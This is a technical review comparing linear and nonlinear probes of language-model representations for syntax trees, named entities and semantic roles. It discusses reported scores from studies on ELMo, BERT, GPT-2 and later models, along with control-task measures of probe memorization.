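These are macro F1 scores, which average the F1 of each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. If an MLP did better mainly on rare labels, it could raise macro F1 by several points and hardly change accuracy. That might explain why Pimentel and colleagues found the two probes nearly equal despite these gaps, but Zhou and colleagues do not report the results for individual labels needed to check this.

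They also do not state whether the classifier without the added MLP is linear. If it already has a hidden layer, the table compares a smaller MLP with a larger one. They used a version of Llama that other researchers had adapted from a left-to-right decoder to take in words on both sides, so its gap may differ from that of the original model.

Zhou and colleagues also tried a graph neural network, which combines the vectors of linked words. They gave it the arcs from an automatic parse of each sentence, but it raised BERT's score to 65.37, less than the MLP did. The gain therefore did not require a parse, since the MLP transformed each word's vector separately.

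### Reading a tree from distances

Hewitt and Manning introduced the structural probe in 2019 to recover a whole tree. It does not classify words or pairs. It learns a matrix *B* that maps each word's vector to a new position, so that words close together in the tree are close together in the new space. The distance is

*d*(*i*, *j*)² = ‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖²

where the double bars denote the length of a vector. During training, *B* changes so that each squared distance approaches the number of arcs on the path between the two words. "Mary" and "old", for instance, should be at a squared distance of 3, because the path runs from "Mary" through "pushed" and "cart" to "old".

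Squared distances can represent any tree exactly, given enough dimensions. The root is at zero, and each arc has its own unit vector, at right angles to all the others. Each word's position is the sum of the vectors on its path from the root. In the example, "Mary" is at *e*₁, "cart" at *e*₂ and "old" at *e*₂ + *e*₃. The difference between "Mary" and "old" is *e*₁ − *e*₂ − *e*₃, whose squared length is 3 by Pythagoras' theorem.

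Researchers turn predicted distances into a tree by computing the minimum spanning tree, the set of arcs that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. The usual score is the undirected unlabeled attachment score (UUAS), the share of true arcs that appear in this tree. "Undirected" means that the probe does not have to determine which word in a pair is the head.

The linear structural probe is linear only in how it moves the vectors. Expanding its squared distance gives

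‖*Bh*ᵢ‖² + ‖*Bh*ⱼ‖² − 2(*Bh*ᵢ)·(*Bh*ⱼ)

The last term multiplies the two words' vectors, as a bilinear probe does. This lets the probe match particular words with each other, so the argument against a weighted sum of two vectors does not apply.

### Nonlinear structural probes

White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, tested whether a nonlinear distance would recover more arcs. They avoided an MLP because it would have many more parameters than the linear probe. Instead they used kernels, functions that measure the similarity of two vectors and imply a distance between them. With a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, the distance becomes

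*d*(*i*, *j*)² = 2 − 2 exp(−‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖² / 2σ²)

*B* is still the only matrix to learn, and σ sets the scale. White and colleagues applied the probes to the last layer of multilingual BERT, using up to 12,000 sentences per language.

| Language | Linear UUAS | RBF UUAS | Gap | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.39 | 60.99 | 2.60 | 6% |
| English | 57.96 | 62.77 | 4.81 | 11% |
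| Finnish | 59.90 | 63.08 | 3.18 | 8% |
| Korean | 68.63 | 71.87 | 3.24 | 10% |
| Tamil | 48.52 | 56.96 | 8.44 | 16% |
| Turkish | 58.87 | 61.67 | 2.80 | 7% |

The improvement was statistically significant in every language. A polynomial kernel beat the linear probe only in English and Tamil, and a sigmoid kernel did worse than the linear probe in all six languages. White and colleagues concluded that BERT encodes at least part of its syntax nonlinearly, in a form that particularly suits the RBF kernel.

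Their explanation starts from BERT's attention mechanism, which determines how much each word's vector draws on the vectors of other words. Attention multiplies the vectors by two matrices, *K* and *Q*, and gives a pair of words a weight proportional to

exp((*Kh*ᵢ)·(*Qh*ⱼ) / √*d*)

where *d* is the number of entries in the multiplied vectors. Now suppose that *Bh*ᵢ and *Bh*ⱼ both have length one. Their squared distance is then 2 − 2(*Bh*ᵢ)·(*Bh*ⱼ), and the exponential in the RBF formula equals a constant times exp((*Bh*ᵢ)·(*Bh*ⱼ) / σ²). Setting σ² to √*d* gives it nearly the same form as attention. BERT might therefore store syntax in a form that lets attention favor words that are close in the tree.

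The resemblance is only approximate. Real vectors need not have equal lengths after the mapping, and attention uses two matrices where the kernel uses one. The probed vectors also came from the last layer, which feeds into no further attention layer. White and colleagues reply that each layer passes most of its input on unchanged, so the last layer should resemble the earlier ones.

More seriously, the RBF kernel cannot change the predicted tree for a given matrix *B*. The RBF distance always rises when the linear distance rises, so both rank word pairs in the same order, and a minimum spanning tree depends only on that order. A linear probe that used the trained RBF probe's matrix would therefore predict the same trees and get the same score.

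So a linear map can recover 62.77% of the English arcs from these vectors, but the linear probe's training failed to find it. The gap is evidence that the RBF probe learned a better matrix, not that a linear structural probe cannot recover the arcs.

White and colleagues describe how this could happen. The RBF distance levels off as words get farther apart, so distant pairs have less and less influence on training. The probe can then be fitted mainly to close pairs, which determine most of the tree. The linear probe must also fit the long distances, even though they don't count toward UUAS. This fits another of their results. In English, Finnish and Korean, the RBF probe had a lower rank correlation than the linear one between predicted and true distances over all pairs of words. They also attribute the UUAS gains to the kernel together with regularization (penalties that restrict the matrix),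 so the penalties may explain part of the difference.

Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe" rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, could not reproduce these results. They found the earlier paper unclear about how to compute the distance between two words, although it does print a formula. In their own version, they apply a function to each word separately and then measure the distance between the results:

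φ(*Bh*) = exp(−‖*Bh*‖² / 2σ²)

On the last layer of BERT, the linear probe scored 66.65 UUAS on English and the new RBF probe scored 69.71, a gap of 3.06 points and an error reduction of 9%. On BERT-large, the scores were 60.10 and 60.77, an error reduction of under 2%. Pal and Pawar do not report repeated runs, so the difference on BERT-large could be noise.

Unlike the earlier kernel, this function can produce a different tree from the same matrix. But the formula as printed reduces each word to a single number. The minimum spanning tree of points on a line is a chain, so no word can have more than two arcs, yet "cart" in the example sentence has three. A score near 70 would be surprising for a probe that can only produce chains, so the code may instead apply the function to each entry of the vector. It is hard to say what can be concluded about BERT from the gap without knowing which function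 produced the scores.

### Decoder models

GPT-2 and most later large language models are decoders, so the vector of a word contains no information about the words after it. Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, found that a linear structural probe could still recover syntactic distances. On GPT-2-XL, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the true distances, the same as on BERT-base.

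They then compared a distance-based probe with an MLP on a task that fits left-to-right reading. The probes imitate a parser that keeps a stack of partly built trees. At each step, the parser either draws an arc between the top two trees, in one direction or the other, or moves on to the next word. The distance-based probe chooses using distances and depths from a linear map, while the MLP predicts the action directly from the vectors of the top two words.

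The MLP parsed the Penn Treebank more accurately than the distance-based probe on both GPT-2 and GPT-2-XL. Eisape and colleagues conclude that these models may represent syntax in a stack-like form that is not necessarily geometric. But the distance-based probe is more restricted than a general linear classifier, because it must draw arcs using a single distance threshold and choose their direction by comparing depths. The MLP may do better because it doesn't have to follow those rules, rather than because it uses nonlinear information in the vectors.

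Studies of larger decoders have continued to use linear structural probes. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) and *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) both project vectors linearly into 64 dimensions and fit a separate probe at each point they examine in the model. The first paper applies its probes to sentences with moved question words and compares the predicted distances themselves. These distances are about 2 to 3, and the grammatical conditions shift them by roughly 0.1 to 0.5. An RBF kernel compresses long distances more than short ones, so it could alter such effects even where it left the tree unchanged.

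Linear maps can also recover the type of an arc from large models. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) uses the distance between two mapped words to predict whether an arc joins them, and the direction from one to the other to predict its type. On Llama-2-7B, this probe matched the structural probe's UUAS. It scored 95% at distinguishing arc types, on a measure where chance is 50%, while the structural probe scored 74%. The improvement came from using direction as well as distance, without a hidden layer, so a low score from one linear probe is weak evidence that the information is encoded nonlinearly.

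High probe scores should also be interpreted with caution. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier evidence that syntactic probes do not generalize well to "Jabberwocky" sentences, which keep English grammar but replace the content words with nonsense. Probes that fail on such sentences may have relied on familiar words.

Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested whether probe accuracy predicts how well a model handles grammar. They trained three kinds of linear syntax probe on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They also gave the models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and checked whether each model assigned the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Across the models, the structural probe's UUAS explained about 5% of the variation in grammatical accuracy, and the relationship was not statistically significant.

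Agarwal and colleagues also compared whether the probe found the arc that matters in a pair, such as the one between subject and verb in an agreement test, with whether the model chose the right sentence. The two agreed only 40% to 60% of the time. An MLP that finds more arcs than a linear probe may therefore be no closer to the information the model uses. Agarwal and colleagues did not test MLP probes, whose accuracy might track the models' behavior better or worse.

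## The gap on named entities and semantic roles

The 4.34-point gap that Liu and colleagues measured on named entities is for ELMo alone. On semantic roles, the few direct comparisons range from a small lead for the linear probe to a lead of almost 4 points for a nonlinear one. Many of the best-known scores on both tasks come from experiments with only one kind of probe, so they can't be used to measure the gap.

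### Four tasks that linear probes handled poorly

The entity result comes from an experiment on tasks where the linear probe did poorly. Liu and colleagues found that linear probes often came close to specialized systems across seventeen tasks. However, the linear probe on ELMo fell short of the best earlier systems by 8.5 points on named entity recognition and 10.5 points on grammatical error detection. They tried larger probes on these two tasks and on two others that require detailed syntax.

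| Task | What the probe predicts for each word | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entities | Whether it belongs to a name, and of what type | "Mary" is a person |
| Error detection | Whether it needs correcting | "push" in "she push the cart" |
| Conjuncts | Whether it belongs to a phrase that a conjunction joins to another | "the sled" in "the cart and the sled" |
| Great-grandparent labels | The type of phrase three levels above it | "Sentence", for "old" in "Mary pushed the old cart" |

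In the last example, "old" belongs to a noun phrase, which belongs to a verb phrase, which belongs to the sentence.

The MLP had 1,024 hidden units, and each score comes from that probe's best layer:

| Task | Linear | MLP-1 | Accuracy gap | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | 82.85 | 87.19 | 4.34 | 25% |
| Error detection | 29.37 | 47.45 | 18.08 | 26% |
| Great-grandparent labels | 67.50 | 78.80 | 11.30 | 35% |

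On conjuncts, the MLP scored 55.09, which was also a significant gain over the linear probe.

The gap on named entities is less than a quarter of the gap on error detection, but on both tasks the MLP closes about the same share of the linear probe's distance from a score of 100. Liu and colleagues chose these two tasks because the linear probe did badly on them, so the gaps are probably larger than the average across the seventeen tasks.

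Error detection resembles the agreement example, which no weighted sum can solve. Switching the language model from ELMo to BERT-large raised the linear probe's score on error detection to 46.46, almost as high as the MLP's score on ELMo. BERT-large may represent errors more linearly than ELMo, or it may contain more information about them. On entities, the same switch raised the linear score only to 84.44.

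Entity scoring also magnifies the gap. The standard script for the CoNLL 2003 corpus counts a name as correct only if the probe gets its type and both its boundaries right. If a probe labels each word correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets 85.7% of three-word names entirely right. At 96% per word, it gets 88.5%, so one more point of word accuracy raises the score on these names by almost three points. This is one reason not to compare the entity gap directly with the 0.1-point gap that Hewitt and Liang measured on tags.

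Liu and colleagues drew two conclusions that are hard to reconcile. They concluded from the linear scores that contextual models capture little transferable information about entities. But when an MLP scored higher, they concluded that the linear probe had needed more capacity to extract the information. If the second conclusion is right, the linear probe had underestimated how much of this information ELMo contained.

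### Missing capacity or missing information

A probe can fail because the vector lacks the information or because the probe is too simple to extract it. To distinguish these causes, Liu and colleagues trained another probe that passes the ELMo vectors through a long short-term memory network (LSTM) before a linear layer. An LSTM reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running summary, so its output for each word also depends on the words before it.

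The LSTM was sized to match the MLP. For 1,024-entry vectors, an LSTM with 200 units has about 980,000 parameters, and the MLP's hidden layer has about 1,050,000. If a linear probe fails only because it is too simple, the LSTM and the MLP should do about equally well. If the LSTM does much better, the other words' vectors must have supplied information that the word's own vector lacked.

The LSTM and the MLP had very close scores on error detection (48.90 and 47.45) and on entities, so Liu and colleagues concluded that the linear probe had lacked capacity on both tasks. The LSTM was well ahead of the MLP on great-grandparent labels (84.96 to 78.80) and on conjuncts, so they concluded that ELMo does not capture the information needed for these two tasks.

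Both causes may apply to the great-grandparent task. The LSTM gained 17.46 points over the linear probe, and the MLP gained 11.30 without seeing any other word's vector. Extra capacity alone could account for almost two thirds of the LSTM's gain. The MLP also reduced error more here than on entities, where Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to a lack of capacity.

They also trained a much larger model to estimate how high the scores could go. It runs a two-layer LSTM with 512 units over the sentence in both directions and then applies an MLP. Its lead over the plain MLP varies widely:

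| Task | MLP-1 | Larger model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error detection | 47.45 | 48.34 | 0.89 |
| Entities | 87.19 | 90.05 | 2.86 |
| Great-grandparent labels | 78.80 | 90.38 | 11.58 |
| Conjuncts | 55.09 | 87.07 | 31.98 |

On error detection, the larger model did slightly worse than the small LSTM, which suggests that the MLP had already extracted nearly everything these probes could find. On entities, the larger model gained almost 3 more points, so some of the missing performance may have required context, especially later words, which the small left-to-right LSTM could not use.

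The LSTM's only input is ELMo's vectors, so a large lead for the LSTM does not prove that ELMo lacks the information. ELMo may hold it in a different word's vector. In "the cart and the sled", for example, the vector for "and" may record the conjunction, and the LSTM can carry that information forward to "sled". The LSTM may also have learned some syntax from the annotated sentences. The scores support only the conclusion that these probes could not extract everything they needed from one word's vector.

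The tie between the LSTM and the MLP on entities is also ambiguous. It is consistent with a nonlinear code for entity types, but equally consistent with both probes being better than the linear probe at memorizing that "Mary" is usually a person, since both have far more parameters.

### Entities in BERT

Probing random models gives some idea of how much an MLP can learn about entities from the labels alone. In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) trained an MLP-1 on CoNLL 2003 entities with three versions of BERT-base: the normal pretrained model, one with pretrained word vectors but random weights in every later layer, and one with entirely random weights.

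They compared the MLP with a probe that removes parts of the model instead of adding a hidden layer. This subnetwork probe learns which of BERT's neurons to switch off, keeps the remaining weights at their pretrained values, and puts a linear classifier on top. During training, each neuron has a switch that can take any value between 0 and 1, and a penalty pushes the switches toward 0. They also fine-tuned BERT, training all its weights on the task.

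| Method | Pretrained BERT | Random layers, pretrained word vectors | Entirely random BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-1 | 84.80 | 69.35 | 53.25 |
| Subnetwork with linear classifier | 87.94 | 68.09 | 30.83 |
| Fine-tuning | 93.68 | 81.80 | 70.08 |

The MLP reached an F1 of 53.25 on a model with random weights. Such a model still gives different words different vectors, so a probe can learn from the labels which words tend to be names. A high entity score from an MLP is therefore not, by itself, evidence of what a model learned in pretraining. However, this does not mean that 53 of the MLP's 84.80 points on pretrained BERT come from memorization, because the MLP may use different information when better information is available.

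On pretrained BERT, the subnetwork probe beat the MLP by 3.14 points, although the subnetwork probe's classifier is linear. It also learned much less than the MLP from the entirely random model. The subnetwork probe has 55,296 switches, each of which ends up essentially on or off, while the MLP's two matrices contain about 1.2 million weights.

This is not a negative accuracy gap, however, because the two classifiers receive different vectors. Switching off neurons changes the model's computation and may rearrange the entity information into a form that a linear classifier can read more easily. Cao and colleagues did not train a linear probe on the unaltered vectors, so the linear-to-MLP gap cannot be calculated from their results.

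Cao and colleagues' MLP may also have been poorly trained. It scored 90.25% on part-of-speech tags from English Universal Dependencies data, while Liu and colleagues reached 95.21% on the English Web Treebank with only a linear probe on BERT-base. The two studies used different versions of BERT and chose layers differently, but an MLP should not score 5 points below a linear probe on such an easy task. Cao and colleagues trained the MLP for the same number of passes through the data as the subnetwork's switches, but with a learning rate (the size of each training step) 4,000 times smaller.

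For the same reasons, subtracting Liu and colleagues' linear score of 82.71 from Cao and colleagues' 84.80 would not give a reliable estimate of the entity gap on BERT. The ELMo comparison is still the clearest measurement of the gap on entities. There seem to be no published comparisons of the two probes on recent decoder models.

### Why edge probing gives no gap

Edge probing, the marked-span format of Tenney and colleagues, is a common source of scores for both entities and roles. For the role of "the old cart" in "Mary pushed the old cart", the probe receives the vectors of "pushed" and of the three words in the phrase, and works as follows:

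1. A trained linear layer transforms each word's vector.
2. The probe combines the vectors within each span into a single vector. It learns how much weight to give each word, so it might rely mostly on "cart".
3. It places the two span vectors end to end and passes them through a two-layer MLP.
4. An output layer gives each possible label its own probability between 0 and 1.

The probe receives only the vectors inside the marked spans. Because Tenney and colleagues used this one design throughout, their scores can show whether BERT does better than ELMo, or better than vectors without context, but not how much the MLP contributes.

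The probe would not be fully linear even without the MLP. Its second step computes the weights from the vectors themselves and applies a softmax, so the result is not a fixed weighted sum of the vectors' entries. This matters only for spans of several words, since a single word always gets a weight of 1.

The probe may also not need to rely on capital letters when it is given the boundaries of each name. BERT's developers recommend the cased version, which preserves capitals, for entity recognition, but Tenney and colleagues found no difference between the cased and uncased versions when the boundaries were given.

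*A Matter of Framing* (Kuznetsov and Gurevych, 2020) uses a linear version of edge probing for semantic roles. To limit what the probe could learn by itself, Kuznetsov and Gurevych removed both the MLP and the combining step. Their probe takes the vector for the first piece of each of the two words and maps the two vectors directly to label scores. Comparing their results with those of Tenney and colleagues would not isolate the effect of the MLP, because Kuznetsov and Gurevych also used multilingual BERT, different data, and single words instead of spans.

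A linear probe can handle a good deal of role labeling when it receives both words. In "Mary persuaded John to leave", John is the patient of "persuaded" and the agent of "leave", so John's vector alone cannot determine the role. A linear probe can still get all three roles right by adding a number for the verb to a number for the participant. A positive total means "agent" and a negative one means "patient":

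| Participant and verb | Participant's number | Verb's number | Total | Predicted role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, persuaded | 1 | 0 | 1 | Agent |
| John, persuaded | −1 | 0 | −1 | Patient |
| John, leave | −1 | 2 | 1 | Agent |

This would fail if two people swapped roles between the same two verbs, creating the exclusive-or pattern. Such sentences are uncommon, so there is no strong reason to expect a large gap when the researcher supplies both words.

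### Direct comparisons on roles

The most thorough comparison on roles is in *DIRECTPROBE* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021), which predicted the relation that a preposition expresses, such as time for "in" in "in October". The paper trained a linear probe (logistic regression) and 20 MLPs with one or two hidden layers, and repeated each run ten times with different random starting values.

On average, the linear probe beat every MLP on four of the five models: ELMo, BERT-large, RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large. On BERT-base, the best MLP averaged 77.48%, between 0.9 and 1.6 points more than the linear probe. The test set has 457 prepositions, so that lead is only four to seven prepositions.

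The MLPs' scores also depended heavily on their random starting values. On BERT-large, one MLP ranged from 64.33% to 72.21% over ten runs, while the linear probe stayed between 72.21% and 72.43%. A researcher who trained that MLP only once could have found it about 8 points behind the linear probe, level with it, or anywhere in between. The linear probe had the higher average on four of the five models, but comparing each probe's best run would have put an MLP ahead on four of the five.

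Zhou and Srikumar also found that flat boundaries could perfectly separate all 46 role labels in the training data. This is weak evidence that roles are encoded linearly, because the training set has only 4,282 prepositions. An average pair of labels has fewer than 200 examples, and a flat boundary in 768 dimensions can separate that few under almost any labeling.

The linear probe did less well on related tasks. When Zhou and Srikumar predicted a preposition's own meaning instead of its role, an MLP had the highest average on four of the five models. For relations between two nouns, such as cause and effect, an MLP was best on all five. The paper reports only the best classifier's score for these tasks, so the size of the gap is unknown.

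*Probing for Predicate Argument Structures in Pretrained Language Models* (Conia and Navigli, 2022) compared a linear and a nonlinear probe that used a verb's vector to predict the verb's sense and the set of roles its participants fill. For "pushed", that set is agent and patient in "Mary pushed John" but only patient in "John was pushed". The probe does not have to identify which participant fills which role, so the task is easier than full role labeling.

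The probes were almost equal on verb senses. With a learned mix of BERT's layers, the linear probe scored 94.4% and the nonlinear one 94.2%. On RoBERTa, the scores were 94.5% and 94.8%. As with tagging, there was little room for improvement. Most verbs in the data have their first listed sense, and even a linear probe on a randomly initialized BERT scored 84.8%.

The role sets produced a clear gap. The scores for BERT are F1, with partial credit for getting some of the roles right:

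| Input vectors | Linear | Nonlinear | Gap | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with random weights | 72.8 | 75.9 | 3.1 | 11% |
| BERT's input vectors, without context | 75.1 | 76.3 | 1.2 | 5% |
| BERT's top four layers | 85.3 | 89.2 | 3.9 | 27% |
| Learned mix of BERT's layers | 85.7 | 89.4 | 3.7 | 26% |

Conia and Navigli attribute the nonlinear probe's higher score to what the probe itself learned, because it gained 3.1 points even on a random model. They therefore argue that the gap does not show that BERT stores role sets nonlinearly. Subtracting the random model's score from the score on the learned mix leaves 12.9 points for the linear probe and 13.5 for the nonlinear one. On RoBERTa, the same subtraction leaves 13.3 and 13.4.

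The result is different when measured by error reduction. The nonlinear probe removed 11% of the shortfall on random BERT and 26% on pretrained BERT, so whether it found anything extra in BERT depends partly on the measure used.

The results for vectors without context are also evidence against an explanation based only on memorizing verbs. These vectors identify the verb directly, so a probe that memorized each verb's usual roles should benefit from them, but the nonlinear probe gained only 1.2 points. The larger gain on random BERT may come from the surrounding words, because even random layers mix some information about the context into each vector.

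Conia and Navigli suggest that a probe on a random model only learns to predict the most common roles. This may explain why both scores are high, but not why the nonlinear probe does better, since a linear probe can also learn to favor common roles by adjusting the constant it adds to each role's score.

### Finding the participants

In the role comparisons so far, the probe either receives the relevant words or only has to identify which roles are present. Full semantic parsing also requires finding which words are related. *Infusing Finetuning with Semantic Dependencies* (Wu, Peng and Smith, 2020) tests this with graphs that link words by meaning. In "Mary persuaded John to leave", such a graph can link "John" to both verbs, whereas a syntactic tree gives each word a single head. The graphs also leave out words with little meaning of their own, such as "to" in this example.

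Wu and colleagues compared a restricted probe with a full parser on semantic graphs and syntactic trees. They call the probe linear, but it is bilinear in the terms used here, because they made it by removing the MLP layers from a parser that multiplies pairs of vectors. The syntax scores are the share of words with the correct head and link type, and the semantics scores are F1 for links and their labels.

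| Model | Syntax: probe | Syntax: full parser | Semantics: probe | Semantics: full parser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 81.0 | 94.6 | 70.4 | 93.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 81.7 | 95.2 | 70.7 | 94.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 77.7 | 95.3 | 67.7 | 94.4 |

On RoBERTa-base, the difference is 13.5 points for syntax and 23.5 for semantics. The probe got the whole semantic graph right, including labels, for 3.1% of sentences, compared with 48.5% for the parser. Wu and colleagues conclude that semantic relations are harder to extract from these models than syntactic ones.

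The full parser has MLP layers but also fine-tunes the language model, and either change could raise the score, so these differences are not accuracy gaps of the kind Hewitt and Liang measured. Fine-tuning alone can make a large difference. In Cao and colleagues' experiments on syntactic dependencies, an MLP on a frozen BERT scored 76.65, while fine-tuning raised the score to 89.93. To separate the two effects, Wu and colleagues would have needed to test a parser with MLP layers on a frozen model.

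The probe's scores may also be too low because of how Wu and colleagues trained it. They used the same learning rate for the probe and the full parser, without tuning it for either. The rate was 2 × 10⁻⁵, which suits small adjustments to a pretrained model, but the probe had to learn its weights from scratch. Conia and Navigli trained their probes with a rate 50 times higher. Undertraining might also contribute to RoBERTa-large's lower probe scores, which Wu and colleagues found surprising.

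### Subjects and objects in recent models

Evidence from recent models suggests that linear probes can recover who did what in very simple sentences. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* tested six models, including Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B, on sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". For each of these three language models, the paper trained separate linear probes to identify the subject, verb and object from the last layer's vector for the final period. The probes were highly accurate on all six models.

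Knowing which words occur is not enough for this task. "The actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor" contain the same words, so the probe has to connect each word with its position in the sentence. The paper explains how a linear probe could do this with tensor product representations. In this scheme, every word has a vector *f* and every role has a vector *r*. The model represents the sentence by multiplying each word's vector by the vector for its role and adding the results:

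*H* = *f*(actor) *r*(subject)ᵀ + *f*(see) *r*(verb)ᵀ + *f*(chef) *r*(object)ᵀ

Each product is a matrix that contains every entry of the word's vector multiplied by every entry of the role's vector. Now take a vector *u* whose product with *r*(subject) is 1 and whose product with the other two role vectors is 0. Multiplying by *u* removes the verb and object:

*Hu* = *f*(actor)

Each entry of *Hu* is a weighted sum of the entries of *H*, with the same weights for every sentence, so a linear probe can find the subject. If the actor and chef swap places, the same weights recover *f*(chef). A suitable *u* exists as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

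A linear transformation of this formula, fitted to the models' vectors, explained more than 60% of the variation for the language models and more than 90% for models trained to produce sentence vectors. The remaining variation could contain nonlinear information, but the paper's main probing comparison did not include an MLP, which might have detected it.

The sentences are also much simpler than those in role-labeling corpora. They all follow one template, with 77 occupations and five verbs, which allows fewer than 30,000 combinations. The subject is always the second word, before the verb, so the probe could rely on word order alone. The template has no passives, such as "the chef was seen by the actor", in which the subject is not the agent. High accuracy on these sentences is therefore evidence of a linear code for grammatical position, and only indirect evidence about semantic roles.

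## How much each probe can memorize about word identity

An MLP probe may beat a linear one on tags, heads or roles only because it has memorized which label usually goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how much a probe can memorize in this way. A control task uses the same sentences, vectors and set of labels as a linguistic task, but assigns each word a label at random, so a probe can succeed only by recognizing the word and recalling its label. On ELMo's first layer, MLP probes were far more accurate than linear ones on the control task, although the two were almost equally accurate on real tags.

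### Building a control task

For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang draw a random tag for each word type and give it to every token of that type. They draw tags according to their real frequencies in the corpus, so if a tenth of the tokens are plural nouns, each type has a one-in-ten chance of being tagged as a plural noun. Common tags therefore tend to stay common, although a rare tag can become common if it is assigned to a frequent word like "the".

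For dependencies, Hewitt and Liang give each word type one of three rules, with equal probability: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last word. A fixed random position such as "the seventh word" wouldn't work because a five-word sentence has no seventh word.

The table applies both designs to "love is blind" and "greed can blind love".

| Word | Real tag | Random tag | Real head | Random rule | Head under the rule |
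|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| love | noun | verb | blind | first word | love |
| is | verb | noun | blind | itself | is |
| blind | adjective | preposition | none (root) | last word | blind |
| greed | noun | noun | blind | last word | love |
| can | modal verb | determiner | blind | itself | can |
| blind | verb | preposition | none (root) | last word | love |
| love | noun | verb | blind | first word | greed |

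"Blind" changes from an adjective to a verb, but its random tag stays the same, so context doesn't help predict it. ELMo's vectors cannot encode the random tags, because the tags are unrelated to the text ELMo learned from.

If a probe trains on the first sentence and is tested on the second, it can memorize the random labels of "blind" and "love" but can only guess those of "greed" and "can". The highest accuracy possible through memorization is therefore the share of test words whose types occur in the training data, plus any correct guesses on the rest.

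Hewitt and Liang don't report this ceiling for their data. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, later ran the same task on the Penn Treebank's test set. One of their MLPs predicted 97.2% of the random tags correctly from ELMo's input vectors, so the ceiling on that set is at least 97.2%. A probe that memorized everything it could would therefore do about as well on random tags as the best probes do on real ones.

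Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, built a control task for part-of-speech tags in six languages, including Swahili, Hausa and isiXhosa. Their MLP-1, with 50 hidden units, did better on real tags than on random ones at every layer in every language except Igbo. They did not train a linear probe, so the gap between linear and MLP probes can't be calculated from their results.

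Aduah and Meyer did not make a control task for named entities, because a name can span several words and it is not obvious how to extend random labels for individual words to whole names. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, avoid the problem by scoring each word's entity tag separately.

### Control accuracy on ELMo's first layer

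Selectivity is linguistic accuracy minus control accuracy, and researchers calculate it by training the same probe design separately on each task. Each table cell gives Hewitt and Liang's control accuracy, followed by selectivity in parentheses. Selectivity can be 0.1 higher or lower than the difference between the rounded accuracies.

| Task and probe | Default | Dropout of 0.4 | Tuned for selectivity |
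|---|---|---|---|
| Tags, linear | 71.2 (26.0) | 67.3 (29.8) | 64.0 (33.0) |
| Tags, MLP-1 | 92.8 (4.5) | 93.4 (4.1) | 80.6 (16.6) |
| Tags, MLP-2 | 93.2 (4.2) | 94.1 (3.4) | 81.7 (15.4) |
| Dependencies, bilinear | 82.4 (6.6) | 73.7 (16.7) | 83.1 (7.9) |
| Dependencies, MLP-1 | 93.0 (−0.7) | 93.1 (0.7) | 84.3 (6.2) |
| Dependencies, MLP-2 | 92.0 (1.9) | 93.5 (1.3) | 89.8 (3.0) |

With default settings, MLP-1's control accuracy on tags is 21.6 points higher than the linear probe's. The development set has 40,117 words, so MLP-1 gets about 8,700 more random tags right. Its 0.1-point lead on real tags amounts to about 40 words.

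On dependencies, MLP-1 learned the random rules slightly better than the real heads, so its selectivity is negative. The bilinear probe's control accuracy was 10.6 points lower than MLP-1's. Hewitt and Liang report a default selectivity of 16.7 for the bilinear probe in their text, but their table lists that figure under dropout and 6.6 under the default. The table is almost certainly right, since the probe's accuracy of 89.0 on real heads minus its control accuracy of 82.4 is 6.6, and another of their comparisons with default settings gives 6.7.

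Hewitt and Liang acknowledge that the linear probe also memorizes a good deal. Because accuracy is measured per token, a probe can score fairly high by learning the random tags of a limited number of very common words.

Geometry helps explain why the MLP does so much better. If a linear probe tags two vectors as "noun", it also tags every point on the straight line between them as "noun". This is because the difference between the score for "noun" and the score for any other tag changes at a constant rate along the line, so if "noun" scores higher at both ends, it scores higher everywhere in between. Each tag therefore occupies a single region with no dents or holes. This works well for real tags if the vectors for nouns are near each other. Random tags give neighboring words different labels and scatter each label across the whole space. An MLP is better suited to this pattern because it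 can give one tag several separate regions.

### Limiting what a probe can memorize

Hewitt and Liang tested whether any of five ways of restricting the probes would lower accuracy on the control task without lowering it on the real task.

| Restriction | Values tried | Result on tags | Result on dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller rank or hidden width | 2 to 45 for tags, 5 to 100 for dependencies | MLPs much more selective at width 10, at little cost | MLPs more selective at width 50, at little cost |
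| Dropout | 0.2 to 0.8 | No consistent benefit for MLPs | Large benefit for the bilinear probe, inconsistent for MLPs |
| Fewer training sentences | 4,000 and 400, down from 39,832 | More selective, at little cost | Much lower accuracy on real heads |
| Weight decay | 0.01 to 10 | Can help at the right value | Especially helpful at the right value |
| Early stopping | 1,500 to 50,000 training steps, down from 100,000 | Little effect | MLPs more selective |

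Reducing the hidden width worked best for tagging. Cutting MLP-1 to 10 hidden units lowered its control accuracy by 12.2 points but hardly changed its accuracy on real tags, so selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6.

Even at this size, MLP-1 memorized much more than a linear probe. Its control accuracy was 80.6%, compared with 64.0% for a rank-10 linear probe of almost exactly the same size. The full linear probe reached only 71.2%, despite having over four times as many parameters as the small MLP. Most of the MLP's advantage on random tags therefore comes from its nonlinearity rather than its greater size.

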